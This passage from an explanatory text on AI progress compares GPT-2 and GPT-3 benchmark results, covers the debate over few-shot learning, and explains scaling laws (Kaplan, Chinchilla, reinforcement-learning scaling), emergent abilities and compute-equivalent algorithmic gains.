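The two models also differ in how OpenAI tested them. At the time, the usual way to make a language model do a task was fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a pretrained model on thousands of labelled examples of that task. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues wrote the examples into the prompt instead. A prompt for one of their word puzzles, cut down to two examples, might look like this:

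```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
asinoc = casino
lyinevitab = inevitably
dengar =
```

The right continuation is "garden". The model does only forward passes, so its parameters don't change, and it keeps nothing it learned from the examples once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning. They usually gave as many examples as fit in the context window, between 10 and 100, so GPT-3's longer window helped. They also tested every task with one example (one-shot) and with none (zero-shot). On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. On open questions, the model had to write the answer.

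Putting examples in the prompt wasn't entirely new. Radford and colleagues had already given GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences before asking for a translation, and sample questions with answers before a trivia question. The GPT-3 researchers made this their main method and measured how well it worked at different model sizes.

Solved examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The passages were chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess the word. Nothing in the ordinary format indicates that the missing word ends the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue it. Radford and colleagues added a filter that banned common continuation words, which raised GPT-2's accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the passages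 as fill-in-the-blank exercises and included 15 solved ones, from which the model could infer that the answer was a single final word. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% without examples to 86.4%. With the same format, the accuracy of the smallest model in the study fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. With only one example, the new format was worse than the ordinary one at every model size, perhaps because one example isn't enough to establish the pattern.

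### How much better GPT-3 was

Few tests have results for both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on several collections of Wikipedia text, but GPT-3's training data contained nearly all of that text, so Brown and colleagues left those tests out. They kept Penn Treebank because it is older than the modern web.

Some of the scores below are perplexities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The middle column shows a 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, that Brown and colleagues trained on GPT-3's data.

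| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Small GPT-3 (1.3 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity, no examples | 8.63 | 5.44 | 3.00 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity, no examples | 35.8 | Not reported | 20.5 |
| CoQA (questions about a text), F1 score, no examples | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to), no examples | 70.7% | 76.9% | 88.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts), with examples | 4.1% | 9.7% | 29.9% |
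| French to English, BLEU score, with examples | 11.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 |

GPT-3 is clearly better in every row. On LAMBADA it comes closer to human accuracy, which is above 95% according to *Better language models*, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2.

But the middle column shows that part of the improvement came without a larger model. The small GPT-3 made about 70% of the gain on French translation, a little over 40% on LAMBADA (measured by the loss), and only about a fifth on Natural Questions. The large share on French fits the change in data, because OpenAI's filter had left only about 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's training text.

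These shares are rough and don't measure the effect of the data alone, because the two teams didn't run the tests in exactly the same way and GPT-2 may have trained for a different length of time than the small GPT-3. They are still large enough to show that GPT-3 isn't just GPT-2 made a hundred times bigger. Someone who attributes the whole difference between the two models to scale will overestimate what scale does.

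### Strong and weak results

GPT-3's best results were on questions of fact. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that it had to answer from memory, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with 64 examples. The best other system that answered from memory was T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model fine-tuned on such questions, which got 60.5%. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents got 68.0%. On two other sets of factual questions, GPT-3 scored lower than the fine-tuned systems.

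Arithmetic was more surprising, because nobody had trained the model to calculate. With 50 solved problems in the prompt, GPT-3 got these shares of answers exactly right:

| Digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| Four | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| Five | 9.3% | 9.9% |

Memorised answers could hardly account for the model's scores of 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed some. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall. Accuracy fell steeply with each extra digit, which suggests that whatever procedure the model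 had learned was unreliable.

GPT-3 did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. In the WiC test, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and none of the phrasings the researchers tried did well. In Adversarial NLI, the model has to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and people wrote the questions to fool language models. Guessing gets about 33%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three rounds, against records of 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%. On reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese high-school students, it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%. It also had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

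Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was partly responsible for this weakness. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it can't use the second sentence when processing the first. Other models of the period processed text in both directions and tended to do better after fine-tuning. If that explanation is right, the weakness came partly from a design choice that OpenAI kept from GPT-2, and a hundredfold increase in size didn't remove it.

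OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. To check whether this had affected the results, the researchers scored GPT-3 again on only the questions that shared no run of 13 words with the training text. Most scores barely changed. The LAMBADA score stayed within half a percentage point, even though a good part of that test was in the training data. The Winograd figure in the table above is less reliable, because 132 of the 273 problems were in the training text in some form, and the score fell by 2.6% on the problems without overlap.

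### Eight models trained alike

Comparing the eight models that Brown and colleagues trained is a much cleaner test of scale than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. The eight models had the same design, mixture of text, number of training tokens (300 billion) and tests, so they differ in little but size and compute.

The table below shows TriviaQA scores for the eight model sizes, with two-digit addition for contrast. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × N × D.

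| Parameters | Petaflop/s-days | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 64 examples | Two-digit addition, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 4.2% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 7.3 | 7.6% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 16 | 14.0% | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 27 | 19.7% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 56 | 31.3% | 42.3% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 140 | 38.7% | 51.6% | 11.9% |
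| 13 billion | 270 | 41.8% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 64.3% | 71.2% | 100.0% |

Every increase in model size improved performance on TriviaQA. With examples in the prompt, each doubling in size added about 6 percentage points on average. A forecaster in early 2020 who had seen only the first seven rows could have correctly guessed that a model with 175 billion parameters would do much better than one with 13 billion. They would only have needed to assume that the trend would continue, without any theory of what the model had learned.

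The same method would have failed for addition. The six models up to 6.7 billion parameters could barely add, and a line through their scores would not have predicted that doubling the size would raise the score from 11.9% to 55.5%. For three-digit addition the jump came later, from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to 80.4% at 175 billion. The study has no model between those two sizes, so the rise may have been more gradual than it looks. The test also counts an answer as right only if every digit is correct, which can hide partial progress.

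Brown and colleagues pointed out that, averaged over many tests, the benefit of having examples in the prompt grew with the size of the model. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from examples. On TriviaQA, however, the examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 16 percentage points and the full GPT-3's by only 7. Perhaps the examples mostly showed the smaller model what form the answers should take, which the larger one could work out from the question.

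These comparisons also show why one early argument against scaling failed. Shortly before GPT-3, *Experience Grounds Language*, a 2020 paper by Yonatan Bisk and others, noted that two large models differed by only 1.5% on LAMBADA although one was twice the size of the other, and concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the larger of those two models, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, by 8 percentage points without examples and by 18 with them. Brown and colleagues presented this as a success for scale. Size does not explain all of the gain, however, because their 13-billion-parameter model also beat Turing-NLG, by more than 4 points without examples, and with the fill-in-the-blank format even their 2.7-billion-parameter model did. Bisk and colleagues had compared models from different developers, which differ in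 more than size, and had taken the small gap between them as a sign that scaling had reached its limit.

### A disappointing paper or a missing ceiling

Early readers of the GPT-3 paper disagreed sharply about it. Within days, the blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic GPT-2 user, criticized it in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), calling the model just a bigger GPT-2. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 had mattered because it showed what happens when a transformer gets much larger. By 2020 several companies had learned that lesson and were building larger models, so nostalgebraist did not consider another one a fundamental advance.

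The results also looked modest from this point of view. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests including WiC, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. That was barely above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 model hundreds of times smaller, and far below the record of 89.0. However, BERT-Large needed 125,000 training examples to reach its score, while GPT-3 needed 32 per test. This is impressive if labelled examples are hard to get, but less so for anyone who just wants the task done well.

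nostalgebraist questioned whether GPT-3 was "learning" from the examples in its prompt. If GPT-3 can already add because it has seen many sums on the web, the examples only indicate that addition is wanted, and one or two should be enough. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth example could convey that the forty-ninth hadn't. If GPT-3 was instead picking up new rules from the prompt, that would be remarkable, and the researchers should have tested it with tasks that nobody could have seen before. They ran one such test, asking GPT-3 to use invented words in sentences after giving it their definitions. Its answers were all plausible, but the researchers tried only a handful of words.

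The results in Brown and colleagues' appendix allow a partial answer:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| SuperGLUE average | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

Two-digit addition fits nostalgebraist's account almost perfectly, since a single example produces nearly all of the improvement. SuperGLUE fits it less closely, with the first example adding 10.7 points and the next 31 only 4.3. Removing stray symbols is harder to explain that way. The model could rarely do it without examples, the task is artificial enough that web text probably contains little like it, and the score kept rising with more examples. Brown and colleagues said they couldn't tell how much of few-shot learning is learning and how much is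 recognising a familiar task, and that the answer may vary from task to task. So nostalgebraist was right that the paper's title claimed more than its experiments established.

The essayist Gwern read the same results very differently. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that the important finding was that the gains from scaling had not flattened out. Other companies' large models had led him to expect this to happen by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss kept falling roughly as OpenAI's researchers had forecast.

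Gwern added that OpenAI had achieved this with a crude design. The architecture dated from 2018, and the model processed text in one direction only and was trained only on text. He also thought poor prompts had lowered its benchmark scores. All of this could be improved, and the model could also be made larger. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million to train, which is a lot for a university but little for a government or a large company.

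Gwern also suggested why size should produce new abilities. A large network contains many partial solutions to the problem of predicting text. Solutions that memorise are simple and quick to learn, so they dominate at first. But a table of memorised sums has to grow with every new sum in the data. With enough data and a large enough network, a general procedure for adding, which doesn't have to grow, becomes the more efficient way to predict, and training favours it. On this account, GPT-2 was too small, or hadn't trained for long enough, to learn such a procedure. The jump in the addition scores fits this explanation, but Gwern proposed it after seeing the results, and the GPT-3 experiments didn't test it by examining the network's internals.

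He also didn't think the standard benchmarks showed what had changed. The Penn Treebank and LAMBADA scores gave no reason to expect the jokes, poems and working computer code that people were getting out of the model. One experiment in the paper supports him. About 80 Americans per model tried to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%.

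Later events favour Gwern on whether there was a ceiling nearby. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, he recalls that the paper met with "much scoffing" and that the consensus was disappointment. He argues that the hypothesis had held up. Developers have since trained far more capable models with far more compute. They did not rely on adding parameters alone, because researchers found in 2022 that GPT-3 had been trained on too little text for its size. Gwern was badly wrong about how people would react. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but the largest computing companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

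nostalgebraist has since reviewed the critique and still endorses most of it, including the complaint about few-shot learning. But the review withdraws the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable, on the grounds that it is valuable to know what happens at a much larger scale even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". It also admits to a misjudgement about practice. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would seriously use a model by writing prompts for it, and was taken by surprise when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 on exactly that basis. Prompting has since become the normal way to use a language model.

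A follow-up essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, made predictions that are easier to check. It predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 or even GPT-2 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities and achieve little. That has turned out to be wrong about today's language models. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

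The prediction may still have been right about the kind of model it described. The systems that did well at the Olympiad had gone through extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they worked on each problem at length before answering. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits, and suggested getting past them by having models learn goals from people, using reinforcement learning and training on images. Developers have done all three while also raising the compute, so the later models can't show how far GPT-3's method would have gone by itself.

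## What a given increase in compute buys

As the GPT-3 models grew, their trivia scores rose steadily, while their addition scores jumped. The loss changes more regularly than either score. Researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and use it to estimate the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which one quantity depends on another through a fixed exponent. For loss and training compute, the simplest version is

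L = (k / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k and α are constants that researchers choose to fit their data. Multiplying C by some factor always multiplies L by the same amount, whatever the starting point. Ten times the compute, for example, multiplies the loss by 10^−α. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted laws of this kind shortly before GPT-3. Their transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The training text was an expanded version of GPT-2's, of which the models got between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The researchers fitted one law for the case where model size is the only limit, one for text and one for compute:

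| What limits the model | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Tokens of text | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute, divided in the best way between the two | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

These returns are small, since halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.050) = 2^20). But the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and design details hardly affected it. For example, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than any model in the fit. For the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train it, the compute law gives a loss of about 1.76 on the text that Kaplan and colleagues used.

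Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to end somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that their own fits eventually contradicted each other. The fits implied that extra compute was best spent mostly on enlarging the model, so the amount of text grew slowly. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the text law allowed for so little text. They suggested that transformers might by then have learned everything there was to learn from text, though they warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Training GPT-3 a few months later took more than a third of that compute.

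### The Chinchilla correction

The contradiction arose because the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. By this rule, the best model for GPT-3's compute budget would have had about 500 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-3. Other developers did build larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

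In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off between model size and training text more carefully. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, giving each model only as much text as the budget allowed. At every budget, the loss was high for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which had seen too little text. The best size lay in between and grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. To get the lowest loss, parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a little over three times when compute grows tenfold.

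To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a slightly better optimiser and a different mixture of text, which may explain part of the difference. But the result was the same in a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues' rule gave a model with about 4.7 billion parameters and the new rule gave one with about 2.8 billion, and the smaller model reached the lower loss.

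Hoffmann and colleagues give two reasons for the different exponents. The first concerns the learning rate, which training programs normally lower gradually. The final loss is lowest when this decline ends at the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and took their results for shorter training from partway through it, when the learning rate was still too high. This made short training look worse than it is. The penalty was probably largest for small budgets, where it would have favoured smaller models trained on more text, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

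The second reason is that Kaplan and colleagues used mostly small models, many with under 100 million parameters. The line relating the best model size to compute bends slightly downward as compute grows, so extending a fit from small models gives sizes that are too large. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the token embedding tables as parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues did not. These tables make up a large share of a small model's parameters, so the difference in counting may explain some of the gap.

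### GPT-3's loss, worked out

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text.

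The first column below applies this formula to GPT-3. The second uses the same compute but with 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb from this work. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6 × 20 × N² = 3.14 × 10^23, so N is about 51 billion. The third uses ten times the compute at the same ratio.

| | GPT-3 as trained | Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | Ten times the compute, 20 tokens per parameter |
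|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion | 162 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for model size | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Penalty for amount of text | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Total loss | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.88 |

About 80% of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Training a smaller model on more text with the same compute lowers the loss by 0.04, and a further tenfold increase in compute then lowers it by about twice as much. A smaller model trained on more text could also match GPT-3 with roughly 40% of its compute.

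Between the second and third columns, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 4%, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts 11%. Their law has no term for unavoidable loss, so under it the whole loss can keep shrinking. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a 10% reduction for ten times the compute, so the two laws roughly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied. At GPT-3's scale, most of the remaining loss is unavoidable. The avoidable part still falls by 29% for every tenfold increase in compute, which may matter more for what a model can do than the fall in total loss.

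The constants are less certain than their decimal places make them look. For the exponent of model size from this third method, Hoffmann and colleagues report a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for a fit to a few hundred noisy training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the result from partly reconstructed data, also examined these ranges. The formula also differs slightly from the 20-to-1 rule, because the rule comes from the other two methods. At GPT-3's compute, the formula's optimum is a model about half as large as the one in the second column, trained on twice as much text. Its loss is 1.95, so any ratio near the best one gives almost the same result.

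Developers also have good reason to depart from the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, because it costs less to run.

### Skill at games

OpenAI Five had no comparable loss, because it learned from reward. Game scores don't follow power laws, so they are a poor substitute. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, a player gets 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. A graph of score against compute is uneven because it reflects how the designers awarded points as well as how the player learns.

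Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured skill in units of compute. They define a player's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to reach that player's average score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10^17 FLOP, every player that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^17, even if its own training used much more.

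The most efficient runs lie on a straight line by definition, so that line isn't a discovery. What Hilton and colleagues discovered is how a player falls short of it when its network is too small or its practice too short:

I^−β = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps played, not the unavoidable loss as before. The other symbols are fitted constants. As in the language formula, there is one penalty for limited size and one for limited experience. Apart from the start of training, the formula fitted every environment tested, including several simple video games and Dota 2.

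For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues used one-on-one matches to save compute and trained networks of many sizes with PPO. The best network size grew with compute C as about C^0.76, which is close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 and far above Chinchilla's 0.50. The resemblance to Kaplan's result may be an artefact, because Hilton and colleagues, like Kaplan and colleagues, measured short training partway through longer runs. They consider it possible that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere.

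Skill at Dota 2 can also be measured by the TrueSkill rating used for OpenAI Five, which needs no redefinition. Hilton and colleagues found that e^(−aT), where T is the rating and a is a constant, roughly follows a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of rating points. The pattern broke down at high ratings, perhaps because networks of this kind were approaching the best play they could achieve.

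These experiments also help quantify Brooks's complaint that networks need far more practice than people. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play one-against-one Dota 2 as well as an infinitely large network would after 5 billion steps. By that estimate, the network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as the person. But people start with a lot of relevant knowledge, while the networks started with none.

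Intrinsic performance can't be used to predict the score a player would get with more compute than anyone has tried, because nobody knows which scores correspond to that much compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, solved this by turning single-player games into contests. They ran every trained agent on the same levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and computed Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For StarPilot and for Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, the ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for an agent to beat the less-trained one about 80% of the time.

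Zheng and colleagues fitted these lines to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and then trained larger agents to check them:

| Game and compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot, 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 10^18 FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax, 10^19 FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

These are good predictions for a hundredfold extrapolation, and much better than those based on average score. But both agents scored about 80 points below them at the largest size. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added about 100 points instead of 224. Another tenfold increase would show whether the line is flattening. Even the largest run used several thousand times less compute than OpenAI Five.

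The Craftax agents also changed strategy during training, which a smooth trend line would hide. At first they scored by fighting enemies. With more training they learned to find the way into a dungeon, which was worth more, and largely stopped fighting. During this switch, a smaller network did better than a larger one with the same compute. The agents were replacing one skill with another, so they didn't need the extra capacity, and the smaller network got more practice from the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not exist for all games.

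### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known use of a scaling law on a large commercial model is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law, plus a constant for the loss that more compute can't remove, to the losses of models trained by the same method with 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

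OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, which is closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, each with tests that check the answer. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and estimated GPT-4's success on each group from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. It predicted the average of the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, which follows an approximate power law, rather than the plain success rate. Five of the six predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

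This method depends on small models succeeding at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, researchers can measure that rate and see whether it improves with size. The method works least well for abilities that small models lack completely, because researchers have nothing to extrapolate from, and these are the abilities forecasters would most like to know about.

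Trends in performance can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remain hard to predict.

### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's addition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Some of their thresholds are:

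| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

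The last case is the WiC test, where Brown and colleagues blamed GPT-3's weakness partly on its left-to-right design. Google's PaLM, which had the same design and used about eight times as much compute, beat chance on the test. So scale did help, although nothing in the GPT-3 results showed that it would.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and others, argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests. For example, suppose an answer has four digits and counts as correct only if all four are right. A model that gets each digit right 54% of the time, independently of the others, gets 0.54^4, or about 8.5%, of the answers right. At 95% per digit, it gets 81%. These results are close to the scores of the two largest GPT-3 models on three-digit addition, so that jump could reflect a much more gradual improvement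 in accuracy per digit. Giving credit for each correct digit would make the curve smoother and easier to extrapolate.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with size even among the smaller models, whose scores stayed near chance. This supports the view that those models were making real progress that the scores didn't measure. But the loss couldn't be used to predict the size at which the score would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur in multiple-choice tests, so strict marking of long answers can't be the whole explanation.

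*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) offers a reason why scores on multiple-choice tests jump and are hard to predict. The scores also depend on the probability that a model gives to the wrong choices. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 10%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 6% to 12%. The model has improved at predicting the right answer but still gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to forecast the probability of every wrong choice too.

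*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, finds that continuous scores smooth out some sudden jumps in performance but not others. In some cases, models that differ only in the random numbers used in training split into those that acquire an ability and those that don't. Larger models may be more likely to acquire it, so the average score rises gradually with size even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A forecaster could then predict how likely a model of a given size is to have the ability, but not whether a particular expensive training run will produce it.

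Schaeffer's argument therefore weakens the claim that these abilities appear suddenly, but it helps a forecaster only if someone has chosen a better measure in advance and small models already score above zero on it. In many practical uses, such as arithmetic, only the all-or-nothing score matters, because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

The size of a drop in loss isn't a reliable guide to how much abilities will change, either. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%, yet Chinchilla scored nearly 8 percentage points higher on MMLU.

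### One recipe, one kind of text and no date

Every scaling law describes a particular way of training. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the older design that OpenAI Five used, on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones, so a law fitted to them would have underestimated what the same compute could do in a transformer. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction also changed how loss falls with compute, without any new principle of learning. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because it had trained the small models in the same way and had put much of its effort into making training behave consistently at all sizes.

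The training method can also change how much compute an ability requires, sometimes by a large factor. Wei and colleagues list an experiment in which training models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions began to help at only 40 million parameters and 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3, with no special training in arithmetic, needed thousands of times as much compute before it began to solve four- and five-digit sums.

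The loss also depends on the text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount, and the two improved in parallel. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiments on another collection of web pages and on computer code. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.50 and C^0.53 respectively, so their rule for dividing compute between model size and training data carried over. The loss itself doesn't carry over, because code and prose aren't equally predictable. The constants change even more between games. Hilton and colleagues found that a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times more training in Dota 2 than in a simple task of naming handwritten digits, although the exponents were similar.

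No accepted theory explains why the loss follows a power law, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that this makes it hard to know when to trust the power law. The fits also assume that new text is available. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. Their experiments went through the data less than once, so they don't show what happens when developers run short of text and have to repeat it.

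These formulas relate loss or skill to compute, not to time. Forecasting when a model will reach a certain loss also requires predicting how fast developers will increase compute and how much their methods will improve in the meantime.

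## How much of the progress came from compute, algorithms and data

A better method and a bigger training run can both lower a model's loss. To compare them, researchers ask how much compute the old method would have needed to do as well as the new one. Dividing that amount by the compute the new method used gives the new method's compute-equivalent gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function, f. For an old method A and a new method A′,

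A with compute C performs as well as A′ with compute C / f(C)

Suppose the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.2 and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, so f(10^20) = 4. Suppose also that the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.6 and the new one needs 10^21, so f(10^22) = 10. The gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent. If f were 4 at every budget, that one number would fully describe the improvement.

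Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A developer who uses the new method with 10^21 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^22, because the old method would have needed that much to perform as well. The figure is always relative to an older method and depends heavily on which one is chosen.

### Early estimates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period. For 2012 to 2018, the paper multiplied a 25-fold gain in efficiency by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the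 largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

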